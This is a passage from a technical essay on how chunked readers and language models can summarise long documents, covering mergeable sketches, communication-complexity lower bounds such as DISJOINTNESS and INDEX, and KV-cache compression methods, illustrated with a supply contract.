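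Higher in a tree, each kept price stands for more originals, so a single merge can cause a larger error, but there are fewer merges. If the combiner always kept the odd positions, the errors could all be in the same direction, and each level could add the same amount. *Optimal Quantile Approximation in Streams* (Karnin, Lang and Liberty, 2016) shows that the total error then grows in proportion to the number of levels. If a coin toss decides between the odd and even positions, the errors partly cancel. When every merge joins summaries that stand for equally many prices, the rank estimate for a given price is off by more than h·n/k with probability below 2e^(−h²), however many levels there are. At 30 bits per price, one of the contract's messages holds 100 prices, so the error exceeds 2% of n with probability below 4%.

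Merging summaries of unequal amounts of data takes a more elaborate structure. Agarwal and colleagues designed one whose size is of order (1/ε) log^1.5(1/ε), which no longer depends on n. According to Domes and Veselý (2026), in *Almost Optimal Relative Error Streaming Quantiles with Full Mergeability*, the *sketch* (small summary) by Karnin and colleagues is now the best available and needs only order 1/ε for a fixed probability of failure. With an error of 2% of n, however, a sketch can't show how large the top 1% of payments are. Domes and Veselý therefore designed a mergeable sketch whose error shrinks towards one end of the list. Its size grows slightly faster than log n.

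Whether mergeable summaries need randomness is less clear. Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that any deterministic mergeable summary that only compares items must grow linearly with n. But Karnin and colleagues, and later Domes and Veselý, list an older deterministic method as mergeable with a size of order (1/ε) log²(εn). They may disagree because Agarwal and colleagues don't allow the designer to know n in advance. This hardly matters for a document, because its length limits the number of prices and the readers can learn that length before they start.

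### How many distinct defined terms are there?

The readers' counts can't simply be added, because "Affiliate" may occur in 60 chunks but should count once. *HyperLogLog*, by Flajolet, Fusy and colleagues, solves this with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each term into a string of bits that looks random. The first few bits assign the term to one of m registers. The reader finds the position of the first 1 in the remaining bits, and the register keeps the largest position it has received. Long runs of zeros are rare, so a large value suggests that the register has received many different terms. A repeated term doesn't change the registers because it produces the same bits each time.

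To merge two messages, the combiner keeps the larger value in each register. Merging the registers is exact, and only the estimate computed from them is approximate. As Pettie, Wang and Yin (2020) note in *Non-Mergeable Sketching for Cardinality Estimation*, all readers must use the same hash function. Readers must also spell each term the same way.

With m registers, the typical error is 1.04/√m of the true number of distinct items. With 2,048 registers of five bits each, the error is about 2% for up to a billion distinct items. The contract's messages have room for 512 registers, which give an error of about 4.6%. The standard formula is unreliable below about 5m/2 items, so for smaller counts Flajolet and colleagues estimate the number as m ln(m/V), where V is the number of empty registers. A contract with 300 defined terms should leave about 285 of the 512 registers empty, and 512 × ln(512/285)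 ≈ 300.

One-pass versions are more accurate but cannot be merged. They keep a running estimate next to the registers. Whenever a term changes a register, they add 1/P to the estimate, where P was the probability that a new term would cause a change. According to *Information Theoretic Limits of Cardinality Estimation* (2020), this reduces the relative variance with m registers from 1.075/m to 0.69/m, so the mergeable version's error is about 25% larger. *Back to the Future* (2017) notes that such estimates "do not survive merging". The running estimates of two chunks both include the terms that the chunks share, and the number of shared terms cannot be computed from the estimates.

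### Summaries that merge by addition

List how often each possible item occurs in a chunk as a vector f. A *linear sketch* multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix A that has far fewer rows than f has entries. For two chunks,

A(f₁ + f₂) = Af₁ + Af₂,

so adding the two messages gives exactly the sketch of the combined text. Agarwal and colleagues call these summaries "trivially mergeable".

The Count-Min sketch estimates how often a given word, such as *indemnify*, occurs. It has several rows of counters, and each row has its own hash function, which assigns every word to one counter in that row. Whenever a word occurs, the reader adds 1 to its counter in each row. Other words share these counters, so a count can be too high but never too low, and the estimate is the smallest of the word's counters. With 58 counters in a row, other words add on average at most n/58 to a given word's counter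 in a text of n words, and the chance that they add more than twice that, about 3.4% of n, is at most 1/2. With three independent rows, the estimate is too high by more than this only if all three counters are, which has probability at most 1/8. At 19 bits per counter, the three rows take 3,306 bits and just fit into a message.

This guarantee is weaker than that of Misra-Gries at the same size, but a linear sketch also allows subtraction. If the parties later delete an annex, the combiner can subtract the annex's sketch from the total without anyone rereading the rest of the document.

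### Merging prose

When a language model condenses two prose summaries into one, the result has no error bound. Merging 100 chunks in pairs takes seven levels. If a given fact survives each merge with probability 0.95, independently of the others, it reaches the top with probability 0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70. Merging ten summaries at a time takes only two levels and raises this probability to about 0.90. If a single summary is instead updated one chunk at a time, a fact from the first chunk has to survive 99 updates, and the probability that it does is about 0.006.

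Real merges are unlikely to be independent. A model that rates a fact as important at one level will probably do so at the next, so facts that survive early merges are more likely to survive later ones. But a survival rate of 0.95 can't apply to every fact. If two messages are already full and have nothing in common, a merged message of the same size has room for roughly half their content. Only a minority of facts can have a high chance of survival, and unless someone specifies which, the model selects them again at each merge.

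Misra-Gries also discards most of the data, but the gap between n and n̂ limits how much any count can have lost. With a prose summary, the combiner can't determine whether a missing fact was never in the chunk or was lost in summarizing. A summary can still be useful without such a limit. Many engineers use t-digest, a mergeable quantile sketch that is usually very accurate, although Domes and Veselý point out that some inputs make its error almost arbitrarily large. Researchers could construct those inputs because the error of a quantile has a definition, unlike the error of a prose summary.

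Cormode, a co-author of *Mergeable summaries*, writes that no single summary captures every property of a data set, even approximately, so a designer has to ask what to preserve and how accurately. A guarantee for notes on a contract would need a fixed schema, such as "the 40 largest payment obligations, with clause numbers and amounts" rather than "the main points". It would also need a defined error, so that anyone with the text could check whether a set of notes is valid, and a merge rule with a proof that merging two valid sets always produces another. For the 40 largest obligations, the rule is to pool both lists and keep the 40 largest, and the permitted error can be zero. Nobody has defined the error for "the main points", so there is no guarantee for a merge to preserve.

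With such a schema, a language model can fill in the message for each chunk and an ordinary program can merge the messages, so the model can introduce errors only when it reads the chunks. If its counts for a party are off by 200 mentions in total across all chunks, the error in the final count is at most the Misra-Gries bound plus 200, no matter how many levels the tree has.

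## How to prove that a small message cannot suffice

In the flat layout, the number of classes into which f sorts the chunks determines how many bits an exact scheme needs. That argument does not cover readers who make random choices and accept an occasional wrong answer, or readers who can reply to one another. Communication complexity, a field Andrew Yao started in 1979, covers these cases too, by reducing them to a problem in which two people each hold one part of the input.

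### Alice and Bob

Alice holds a string x and Bob holds a string y. Neither knows the other's string, and together they want to compute a yes-or-no function f(x, y). They agree on a protocol beforehand and cooperate fully. The *communication complexity* of f is the smallest number of bits that suffices for some correct protocol on every pair of inputs. For a document, x is the text before some cut and y is the text after it.

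In a *one-way* protocol, Alice sends one message and Bob answers from that message and y, as at every step of a sequential layout. In a *simultaneous* protocol, Alice and Bob each send one message to a referee who has seen neither string, as in a flat layout with two chunks. In a protocol with several rounds, Alice and Bob take turns, and each message may depend on all earlier ones. Bob can do the referee's computation himself, so a one-way protocol can replace any simultaneous one, and a one-way protocol is a protocol with one round. A lower bound that holds for any number of rounds therefore also holds for one-way and simultaneous protocols.

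A *deterministic* protocol uses no randomness and must always be right. A *randomised* one may toss coins, and must be right with probability at least, say, 2/3 on every pair of inputs. With *shared* randomness, both people see the same random bits without communicating. With *private* randomness, each tosses their own coins and must send bits to tell the other the results. Roughgarden (2015) explains in *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* that the exact error rate matters little. If a protocol is right 51% of the time, Alice and Bob can run it 10,000 times and take the majority answer, which is right more than 90% of the time. They then send 10,000 times as many bits, however long the strings are.

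### Counting the messages

Suppose the first half of the contract excludes certain products in a catalogue of 5,000 from the supply, and the second half orders products from the same catalogue. The task is to determine whether the second half orders any excluded product. In a sequential layout, the reader of chunk 51 has only a 3,320-bit message about the exclusions.

There are 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of excluded products but only about 2³³²⁰ messages, so two different sets must lead to the same message. Some product belongs to only one of these two sets. Suppose that product is the only one ordered in the second half. The later readers then receive the same message and read the same text in both cases, so they give the same answer. The right answer is yes for one contract and no for the other, so the scheme gets at least one of them wrong.

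This argument, which also showed earlier which chunks can share a summary, works for any f. Suppose there are K possible first halves, and for any two of them there is some second half for which the correct answers differ. Then Alice needs K different messages, and if they all have the same length, each must be at least log₂ K bits long.

### Longer conversations and fooling sets

Counting Alice's possible messages no longer works if Bob can speak first. In the INDEX problem, for example, Bob wants one bit of Alice's n-bit string. She has to send all n bits if she doesn't know which one he wants, but he can tell her which one in about log₂ n bits.

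For longer conversations, the proof counts *transcripts*, the complete records of what Alice and Bob send. Suppose the input pairs (x, y) and (x′, y′) produce the same transcript. Then (x, y′) produces it too. At each step, Alice has the same input and has received the same messages as in the first conversation, so she sends what she sent then. Bob likewise sends what he sent in the second. The same argument works for (x′, y). The pairs with a given transcript therefore form a *rectangle*, meaning every combination of some set of Alice's inputs with some set of Bob's. A deterministic protocol gives the same answer for every pair in the rectangle.

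A *fooling set* is a collection of input pairs that all have the same correct answer, chosen so that swapping Bob's inputs between any two of them produces at least one pair with the opposite answer. No two members can share a transcript, so a fooling set with K members needs at least K different transcripts, and some conversation must contain at least log₂ K bits.

The question about excluded products is an instance of DISJOINTNESS, which asks whether two sets have no element in common. The answers for a catalogue with two products, a and b, are as follows.

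| Alice's set | Bob has {a, b} | Bob has {b} | Bob has {a} | Bob has nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | **yes** | yes | yes | yes |
| {a} | no | **yes** | no | yes |
| {b} | no | no | **yes** | yes |
| {a, b} | no | no | no | **yes** |

The bold entries pair each set with its complement, and they form a fooling set. With n products there are 2ⁿ such pairs. If S and T are different sets, one of them, say S, contains a product that T lacks. That product belongs to the complement of T, so S and the complement of T overlap. DISJOINTNESS therefore requires at least n bits in the worst case, however many rounds Alice and Bob use. For the catalogue of 5,000 products, that is at least 5,000 bits.

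EQUALITY is the problem of deciding whether x and y are the same string. The 2ⁿ pairs (x, x) form a fooling set, because swapping inputs between any two of them gives unequal strings. EQUALITY therefore also requires n bits. Roughgarden uses the same pairs to show that deciding which of two n-bit numbers is larger requires n bits as well.

### Fingerprints for EQUALITY

Suppose a contract's Annexes A and B, each 100,000 tokens long, should be identical. A deterministic check may need 1.66 million bits, which would fill 500 messages. A *fingerprint*, a short random hash that very probably differs when two strings differ, needs far fewer bits.

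With shared randomness, Alice and Bob look at a random string r with as many bits as x and y. Alice adds up the bits of x in the positions where r has a 1, and tells Bob whether the sum is odd or even. Bob adds up the bits of y in the same positions and compares. Take x = 1011 and y = 1001. If r = 0110, Alice adds her second and third bits and gets 1, while Bob gets 0, so Bob knows that x and y differ. If r = 1100, they add their first two bits and both get 1, so Bob does not detect the difference.

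Equal strings always pass this test, and unequal strings fail it with probability exactly 1/2. Unequal strings differ in at least one position, and we can treat the bit of r at that position as drawn last. If that bit is 0, neither sum changes, but if it is 1, exactly one sum changes between odd and even, because only one of the strings has a 1 there. So one of the two outcomes makes the sums disagree, whatever the other bits were. With two random choices of r, the test misses a difference with probability 1/4, and with twenty it does so about once in a million. The number of bits in the message doesn't depend on the length of the annexes.

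With private randomness, Alice must also tell Bob which random choice she made. She can treat x as a number, pick a random prime p, and send p and the remainder of x divided by p. If x = 182 and y = 187, choosing p = 7 gives remainders 0 and 5, which reveals the difference, but p = 5 gives 2 for both. The remainders of two different numbers match only if p divides x − y, and a number below 2ⁿ has fewer than n different prime factors. For the annexes, fewer than 1.7 million of the about 203 million primes below 2³² would give matching remainders. If Alice picks p at random from the primes below 2³², 64 bits are enough for an error rate below 1%.

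Longer strings require larger primes, but the message still needs only order log n bits. Roughgarden notes that no protocol with private randomness can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Newman's theorem, from 1991, shows that replacing shared randomness with private randomness never adds more than order log n bits. Alice and Bob can agree in advance on a list of order n random strings that works for every input. Alice then picks a string from the list and sends its position along with her message.

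Fingerprints also work for annexes that span many chunks. With the odd-or-even version, the reader of each chunk sends its result and the combiner adds the results, provided the readers know where in the annex their chunks begin. An ordinary program should do the arithmetic. The random choice must be independent of the text, because someone who knew p could write two different annexes with the same remainder. A fingerprint tests only for exact identity, so it can't distinguish a changed comma from a changed price.

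### Why DISJOINTNESS stays expensive

DISJOINTNESS has no such shortcut. Kalyanasundaram and Schnitger proved in 1992 that it requires order n bits of communication, even with shared randomness and any number of rounds, and Razborov published a simpler proof in the same year. In EQUALITY, a single difference anywhere makes the inputs unequal, so a random sample of sums will soon detect one. Detecting a difference is not enough to decide DISJOINTNESS, because two sets of products usually differ in many places whether or not they overlap, and the answer can depend on a single product.

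The proof starts from an observation Yao published in 1983. A randomised protocol is a random choice among deterministic ones. Suppose we can find a way of drawing the sets x and y at random for which every deterministic protocol with a small message errs more than, say, 1% of the time. Then every randomised protocol with a small message errs more than 1% of the time on average over these draws, so there is at least one pair on which it errs that often. It is therefore enough to find such a way of drawing the sets.

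Several obvious ways to draw the two sets at random make the problem too easy. If each product is in each set with probability 1/2, the sets are disjoint with probability (3/4)ⁿ, which is already about 0.3% for 20 products, so Bob can always answer "they overlap" without hearing from Alice. If each set contains only about √n products, both answers are reasonably likely, but Alice can list her set in about √n log₂ n bits. Roughgarden reports that a protocol using roughly this many bits exists whenever the two sets are drawn independently. To make the problem hard, the sets must therefore be large and correlated. Razborov used sets of n/4 products each, which have nothing in common with probability 3/4 and exactly one product in common with probability 1/4.

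A deterministic protocol that rarely errs on these pairs must answer "disjoint" on most of the disjoint pairs, and few of the pairs that get this answer can overlap. An averaging argument shows that at least an eighth of the total probability lies in rectangles of the protocol that consist almost entirely of disjoint pairs. Razborov's main step was to prove that every such rectangle has probability at most 2^(−cn) for some constant c > 0. If Alice's and Bob's possible sets both formed large collections, too many of the combinations would overlap. The protocol therefore needs at least 2^(cn)/8 rectangles, each with its own transcript, and so at least cn − 3 bits.

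"Order n" leaves the constant open, so we can't use this theorem to decide whether 3,320 bits are enough for a catalogue of 5,000 if we allow some errors. Roughgarden's proof for one-way protocols shows that if n is at least 300 and Alice sends at most n/10 bits, then for some pair of sets Bob is wrong with probability at least 1/8. With the contract's 3,320 bits, this result applies to catalogues of 33,200 products or more.

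### Cutting the document in two

Alice and Bob can simulate any scheme for reading a document by cutting the document at some point. Alice plays all the readers before the cut, and Bob plays everyone else, including the combiner. They need to exchange only the messages that cross the cut. Together, these messages must contain at least as many bits as the communication complexity of f, because otherwise Alice and Bob could compute f with fewer bits than the minimum required. *Tight Bounds for Set Disjointness in the Message Passing Model* (Braverman, Ellen and colleagues, 2013) describes the same method for computer networks, where the aim is to find a *sparse cut*, one that little communication crosses.

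The method became a standard tool for streaming algorithms, which read data in order with limited memory. Alice runs the algorithm on her part and sends Bob the contents of its memory, and Bob continues from there. The memory therefore needs at least as many bits as the best one-way protocol sends. If the algorithm reads the data p times, Alice and Bob pass its memory between them 2p − 1 times, so DISJOINTNESS requires on the order of n/p bits of memory.

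The contract can be cut in the same way. For the tree, suppose the last merge joins a message about chunks 1–64 with one about chunks 65–100, and that all the exclusions are in the first group and all the orders are in the second.

| Layout | Cut after chunk | Messages that cross | Bits that cross, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, read once | 50 | 1 | 3,320 |
| Sequential, read twice | 50 | 3 | 9,960 |
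| Tree with pairwise merges | 64 | 1 | 3,320 |
| Flat | 50 | 50 | 166,000 |

An exact answer about the excluded products takes 5,000 bits, so a single sequential reading and the tree must each fail on some contract. Two sequential readings can succeed, for instance by checking 3,000 products in the first and the other 2,000 in the second.

The flat layout can succeed too. If each mention of a product takes ten tokens, a chunk can mention at most 400 of the 5,000 products, and about 2,000 bits are enough to specify which ones. Each reader can therefore report every product in its chunk, but only in a dense code, because 400 names don't fit in 200 tokens. The sequential layout fails at the same bandwidth because a single message must hold the information that the flat layout spreads across 50 messages.

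Cutting gives a lower bound on the total number of bits that cross the cut. If 50 messages cross it and the bound is n bits, the messages must average at least n/50 bits, but any one of them may be empty. To bound a single message in the flat layout, we can give Alice one chunk and Bob the rest. Her input is then only 4,000 tokens long, which limits how hard the problem can be.

### The price of an exact count

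HyperLogLog estimates the number of distinct defined terms from a few hundred registers. An exact count needs a much larger summary, because it could be used to solve DISJOINTNESS, which requires long messages.

Suppose a contract's possible terms are numbered from 1 to n, and its first half uses terms 1, 3 and 4 while its second half uses terms 2, 4 and 6. Each half uses three terms, but together they use only five different ones, so they must share a term. In general, the halves have no term in common exactly when the number of distinct terms in the whole equals the sum of the numbers in each half. If a running summary of s bits made it possible to count distinct terms exactly, Alice could send Bob the summary of her half along with its number of distinct terms, which takes about log₂ n more bits, and Bob could then decide DISJOINTNESS. So s + log₂ n must be at least of order n, even if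 the count only has to be right two-thirds of the time. If the count must always be right, 5,000 possible terms require a summary of at least 4,987 bits.

HyperLogLog avoids needing space proportional to n by being both random and approximate. Alon, Matias and Szegedy proved that it needs to be both, since a deterministic summary that always estimates the number of distinct items to within a small fixed percentage also needs that much space.

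Halving HyperLogLog's error takes four times as many registers. Roughgarden shows that every one-pass method needs order 1/ε² bits for a relative error of ε, as long as ε is at least about 1/√n. The proof represents each half of the document as a string of bits, with a 1 in position i if that half uses term i. The number of positions where the two strings differ is twice the number of distinct terms in the whole document, minus the number in each half. In the example, this is 2 × 5 − 3 − 3 = 4. An approximate count of distinct terms therefore gives an approximate number of differences. Deciding whether two n-bit strings differ in more or fewer than half their positions, by a margin of order √n, requires a one-way message of order n bits.

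DISJOINTNESS also limits what we can learn about the most frequent item. If each half lists every product at most once, the highest count in the contract is 2 when the halves share a product and 1 when they don't. Estimating the highest count to within 20% is enough to tell these cases apart, so this estimate takes order n bits. The Misra-Gries summary is consistent with this bound because its error, though small compared with thousands of mentions of a party, is too large to show whether a product in a long list occurs once or twice.

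### When every reader must send a lot

With 100 readers, a two-party lower bound of order n implies only that they send at least order n/100 bits each on average. Braverman and colleagues prove a stronger bound for a related question. Each of k players holds a set of items from a list of n, and they want to know whether some item is in *all* k sets. Each player exchanges messages only with a coordinator, over a private channel, and everyone's random bits are private. If k is at least of order log n, they must exchange order nk bits in total, counting both directions, which averages to order n per player. For smaller groups, *Graph Spanners in the Message-Passing Model* (2019) states a weaker bound of order n bits in total, which holds for any two or more players.

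Suppose each of k readers, say 100, has a schedule listing some of n products, and a combiner must determine whether any product appears in every schedule. The hard products to rule out are those missing from only one schedule, because the combiner may have to ask many readers before it finds that schedule. It could instead tell the readers which products are still in doubt, but that takes order n bits for each reader. The bound depends on the channels being private. If everyone could read every message on a common blackboard, order n log k bits would be enough, because for each product someone could write down the first schedule that lacks it.

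The theorem doesn't cover the question of whether any *two* schedules share a product, which takes less communication to answer. If no two schedules overlap, they contain at most n products in total. The readers can therefore send the sizes of their lists first. If the sizes add up to more than n, two schedules must overlap. Otherwise, the readers send the lists. For 100 schedules and 5,000 products, this takes about 66,000 bits, compared with 500,000 if every reader sends one bit for each product in the catalogue.

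### What the bounds assume

Like the negative results for exact schemes, these bounds are for the worst-case document. How much that weakens them in practice is discussed under factored cognition. The randomised bounds also apply only to schemes that must keep their error rate low on every document. A scheme that may be wrong half the time needs no messages, because the combiner can toss a coin.

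The bounds apply to better models too, because the proofs allow Alice and Bob unlimited computing power and count only their messages. Access to the text can help, however. Schnabel and colleagues apply the same kind of cut inside a single language model, between an earlier and a later part of its input, and also give both sides unlimited computing power. But they let the side with the later part read it and then select a limited number of earlier tokens to look at. With one such token and one bit of summary, that side can solve both EQUALITY and DISJOINTNESS. In the contract, a reader who already has the list of orders can search the exclusions for any product on it, and a single match is enough to answer the question.

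## Summaries written with and without knowing the question

A reader who knows the question writes a *query-aware* summary, which only has to cover that question. If the question is whether a contract mentions arbitration, one bit per chunk is enough. A reader who has to write before anyone asks a question writes a *query-oblivious* summary, which has to contain that bit along with the answers to everything else people might ask later.

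### The INDEX problem

In the INDEX problem, Alice has a string of n bits and Bob wants one of them. Alice can send just that bit if she knows which one he wants, but she must send all n if she doesn't know and he can't tell her. The proof is the same counting argument used for the excluded products. With fewer than n bits, two different strings would share a message, and Bob might want a bit where they differ. For example, Alice could be a reader taking notes on the contract today for a colleague who will ask one of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about it next week, where each bit is the answer to one question.

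Allowing some wrong answers helps less than one might expect. Suppose Bob must be right with probability at least p > 1/2, whatever the string and the position. Ambainis, Nayak and colleagues, in *Dense Quantum Coding and a Lower Bound for 1-way Quantum Automata*, prove that Alice then has to send at least

(1 − H(p))n bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

H is the *binary entropy*. It measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about a yes-or-no answer that they can guess correctly with probability p. A coin toss gives H(1/2) = 1, and certainty gives H(1) = 0.

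To prove the bound, suppose Alice chooses her n-bit string by tossing a fair coin, so Bob starts with n bits of uncertainty about it. A message of b bits can remove at most b of them. After reading it, Bob can guess any single bit correctly with probability p, so at most H(p) bits of uncertainty remain about each one, and at most nH(p) about the whole string. Therefore b must be at least n − nH(p).

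For n = 1,000 and p = 0.9, H(p) is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.469, so Alice needs at least 531 bits. The table compares this bound with a simple method in which Alice and Bob agree on a random set of positions, Alice sends the bits at those positions, and Bob guesses each of the other bits by tossing a coin.

| Probability of a right answer | Lower bound for 1,000 bits | Sending some bits and guessing the rest |
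|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29 | 200 |
| 75% | 189 | 500 |
| 90% | 531 | 800 |
| 99% | 919 | 980 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Ambainis and colleagues also construct a scheme that comes within about 7 log₂ n bits (70 bits here) of the bound. It uses a list of standard strings such that every possible string agrees with one of them in about 90% of positions. Alice sends the number of the standard string closest to hers, and a random shuffle of the positions keeps the errors from always falling in the same places. Prose notes are more like the last column, since they include some facts and leave out others.

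*Quantum Random Access Codes with Shared Randomness* (2008) points out that if a reader can get any one bit from a message, they can get all of them in turn, each with the same probability, because reading the message doesn't use it up. A stored summary that can answer any later question must therefore contain most of the answers to all of them, even if people ask only one. For example, no short note could let someone look up any number in a telephone directory.

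The bound applies to independent facts. Many facts in a contract follow from others, or are what any lawyer would expect, and a summary can leave those out. A summary can also preserve some facts more accurately than others. *Quantum Proofs for Classical Theorems* (2009) states the bound for unequal probabilities, where a bit that Bob can recover with probability pᵢ adds 1 − H(pᵢ) to the total. If 100 of the 1,000 facts need 99% accuracy and the rest can be guessed at random, the bound falls to 92 bits, but someone has to decide in advance which 100 facts matter.

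### Looking up a value when every reader has the question

In the lookup theorem of Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, the number of messages stays constant because only one agent reports to the manager. Each agent checks whether its own chunk contains the key, and the one that finds it sends the stored value.

This is consistent with INDEX, because the theorem assumes agents "which also have access to the query". Without the query, an agent whose chunk contains 400 keys with one-bit values would have to send 400 bits to be sure of including the right one. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to notes made before the query is known. It also doesn't count the communication needed to give every agent the query, and the total work still grows with the number of agents, since they all have to search their chunks again for each new question.

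An experiment by Rizvi-Martel and colleagues with an older model, Llama-3.3-70B, supports the theorem. They hid a fact at 11 depths in documents of 11 lengths, from 10,000 to 100,000 words. A chain of readers that all had the question found the fact every time in 119 of the 121 combinations of depth and length, and at least 70% of the time in the other two. A majority vote among several readings of the whole document failed every time in five of the combinations.

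### Questions that arise inside the document

Knowing the user's question is sometimes not enough to decide what a summary should keep. Suppose a user asks how many days the supplier has to deliver the "Critical Goods". Clause 40 is a table that fills a whole chunk and lists 400 products, each with a delivery period of up to 1,000 days. Clause 2, in the first chunk, defines "Critical Goods" as product 217. A reader who sees only clause 40 and the question can tell that the table is relevant, but not which of its 400 lines the user needs.

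This is INDEX again, with the reader of clause 40 as Alice, but Bob's position now comes from clause 2 rather than from the user. If the readers work independently, the reader of clause 40 knows the user's question but not the position. To guarantee an exact answer, its message must distinguish all 1,000⁴⁰⁰ possible tables, which takes 400 × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 3,986 bits. A message has at most 3,320 bits, so every scheme fails on some contract of this kind.

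This problem arises when the wording doesn't show the connection between clauses, as with a list of product numbers. If clause 40 instead said "the Supplier shall deliver the Critical Goods within 14 days", its reader could copy that sentence, and the combiner could add the definition from clause 2. A system can reduce the problem by collecting all definitions first and giving them to every reader along with the question. This works if the definitions are easy to recognise, though a chain of dependencies may need another round for each link.

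### Reading order and second readings

A sequential layout solves the example without extra rounds, as it did for the address of the supplier's parent company, because the definition comes before the table. If the definitions were in an annex at the end, the running summary would have to hold the whole table until the annex, and the bound of 3,986 bits would apply to the summary.

Arora, Timalsina and colleagues (2024), in *Just read twice*, studied this effect in recurrent language models, which read a text from left to right with a memory of fixed size. Such a model has to remember only one fact if the question comes before the document, but all of them if it comes after. They made this precise with DISJOINTNESS, where the model has to store the set it reads first to compare it with the second, and so needs less memory if the smaller set comes first. The supply contract might exclude 3,000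 of the 5,000 products in its catalogue and order only 20. A reader who gets the orders first has to remember 20 product numbers, which takes about 260 bits, while remembering the exclusions can take nearly 5,000. In a test with sets of up to 1,024 elements, models did better when the smaller set came first, and the difference tended to be larger for models with less memory.

Reading everything twice makes the order less important, since the model has already seen both sets by the second reading. Arora and colleagues prove that a model that reads the input p times needs memory at least of order 1/p times the size of the smaller set, whereas the bound for a single reading depends on the larger set. When they repeated the document and the question in the prompt, the accuracy of 16 recurrent models rose by an average of 11.0 points over six tasks. These were small models from 2024, with at most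 2.8 billion parameters, and the original prompts had at most about 1,000 tokens. Limited memory can't fully explain the gains, because two transformers with 1.3 billion parameters each also gained 8.6 and 10.0 points, and transformers keep everything they have read.

Part of the rest may come from how transformers process text. As Schnabel and colleagues explain, a transformer computes its representation of each token from that token and the ones before it. If the question comes last, the model has processed the whole document without it. The model can still attend to individual earlier tokens, and attending once to the right one solves INDEX without any summary. But it can only attend to what it has stored, and storing a long document takes a lot of memory.

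### Compressing what a model has already read

For each token it reads, a transformer stores pairs of vectors, called keys and values, at many places in the network. To process a later token, it computes a query vector, compares it with the stored keys and takes most of its information from the values whose keys match best. The weight it gives each value is called *attention*. The stored keys and values, known as the *KV cache*, can take up more memory than the model itself. *KVzip* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose parameters take up 28 GB and whose cache for 120,000 tokens takes up about 33 GB. Many researchers have therefore looked for ways to discard most of the cache. What remains is like the message in INDEX, whose recipient will ask a question later.

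*Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers* (Haris and Onak, 2025) turns this comparison into a proof. Alice writes her string into the values, one row of bits per token, and gives the tokens keys that point in almost perpendicular directions. To read row i, Bob enters a long query vector along key i. Nearly all the attention then goes to value i, so he can read that row from the output. A compressed cache that reproduced attention's output for every query, even approximately, would therefore solve INDEX. For n tokens with vectors of dimension d, such a cache needs order nd bits of memory, provided that d is at least of order log n. It can be much smaller only if the text has some regularity to exploit, as real text does.

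Many compression methods assume that the question is available when they compress the text. SnapKV, for example, keeps the tokens that receive the most attention from the last 64 tokens of the prompt, which usually include the question. Kim and colleagues found that a model using SnapKV answers accurately if it processes and compresses the text again for each question. When they reused the cache compressed for the first question, accuracy on later questions fell sharply.

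*How Query Visibility Changes KV-Cache Compression Rankings* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) measured how much six compression methods depend on seeing the question. The tests used three models and *RULER*, a benchmark of synthetic tasks such as finding facts hidden in filler text. The two conditions differed only in whether the question came before or after the compression. The table shows how much better or worse four of the methods did than the best of three simple rules, on a scale from 0 to 1. The best rule was usually to keep the beginning of the text and its most recent part.

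| Method | Which tokens it keeps | Question hidden | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | Those with the most attention from the last 64 tokens | −0.066 | +0.132 |
| TOVA | Those with the most attention from the last token | +0.095 | +0.198 |
| Expected Attention | Those likely to get attention from future queries | −0.051 | −0.027 |
| KeyDiff | Those with unusual keys | +0.171 | +0.183 |

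Without the question, SnapKV does worse on average than the simple rules, because the last 64 tokens are then just the end of the document. KeyDiff, which never uses the question, performs about the same. Luo and colleagues suggest that methods whose scores depend more on the question lose more when it is hidden, but they call this a hypothesis because it rests on a ranking of only six methods. RULER's repetitive filler also helps KeyDiff, and other methods matched or outperformed it on more natural text.

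KVzip, the method of Kim and colleagues, is query-oblivious, meaning that it compresses the cache without knowing the question. It has the model repeat the document from its cache, 2,000 tokens at a time, records the highest attention each stored key-value pair receives, and discards the pairs with the lowest scores. The idea is that if the model can reconstruct the text from a cache, it should also be able to use that cache to answer any question about the text. On most of 12 data sets, KVzip could discard up to 70% of the cache with little effect on performance. For summarisation and highly repetitive texts, it could discard 90%, but performance on one of the retrieval tasks had already dropped at 70%.

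The losses become severe at smaller cache sizes. According to *RestoreKV* (2026), KVzip scores 38.2 out of 100 on RULER with texts of about 4,000 tokens when it keeps 5% of the cache. The contract's messages are also 5% of the size of its text, although a cache entry contains far more bits than a token. *RestoreKV* raises the score to 73.2 by using part of the same space for new entries, which a trained add-on computes from the full cache before the rest is discarded.

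Another approach is to guess what people will ask. *Rehearse Everything, Remember Nothing* (2026) has the model repeat only the facts that a question could be about, instead of the whole text. On RULER, this adds 23.5 points when 5% of the cache remains and 41.9 points at 3%. In *KV²*, Wesch, Liu and Niehues (2026) similarly pick out informative tokens with a score that takes little compute, and have the model reprocess only those. With 2% of the cache, this beats the next best method by more than 40 points on RULER texts of about 16,000 tokens. Both results fit the version of the bound with unequal probabilities, in which a summary saves space by leaving out some facts. But RULER is a favourable test, because a fact hidden in filler is easy to recognise as something people will ask about, while the important detail in a contract may look like all the others.

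Guesses can also fail. Expected Attention is designed to work without the question, but in *VarRate* (2026) it lost 21.68 points, more than any other method, when the question was no longer part of the compressed text. The uncompressed models' scores changed by less than a point. Luo and colleagues found a much smaller drop for Expected Attention, but in their tests it did worse than the simple rules even with the question visible.

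*RefineKV* (Lian, Zhai and Liu, 2026) measures how much of the cache different queries need. A query here is one step in generating text, not a user's question. A single query needs 17.6% of the cache on average to cover 90% of its attention, but all the queries together need 96.4%. The method therefore keeps the whole cache. It also stores a short summary of each block and uses these summaries at every step to decide which blocks to read in full. This makes generation up to 1.66 times faster but saves no memory.

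### Reading once or once per question

A query-aware reading of the contract uses about 420,000 tokens per question: 400,000 for the readers and up to 20,000 for the combiner. If 50 questions arrive one at a time, the total is 21 million tokens. With query-oblivious notes, the readers read the contract once and the combiner reads the notes 50 times, for a total of 1.4 million tokens. That is one-fifteenth as many, but any detail the notes omit is missing for all 50 questions.

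*EchoPress* (2026) measures the extra work KVzip does to prepare its summary at 2.1 to 2.2 times the work of first reading the text. Reading and compressing the text therefore takes about as much work as reading it three times, which is less than rereading it for every question if there are four or more.

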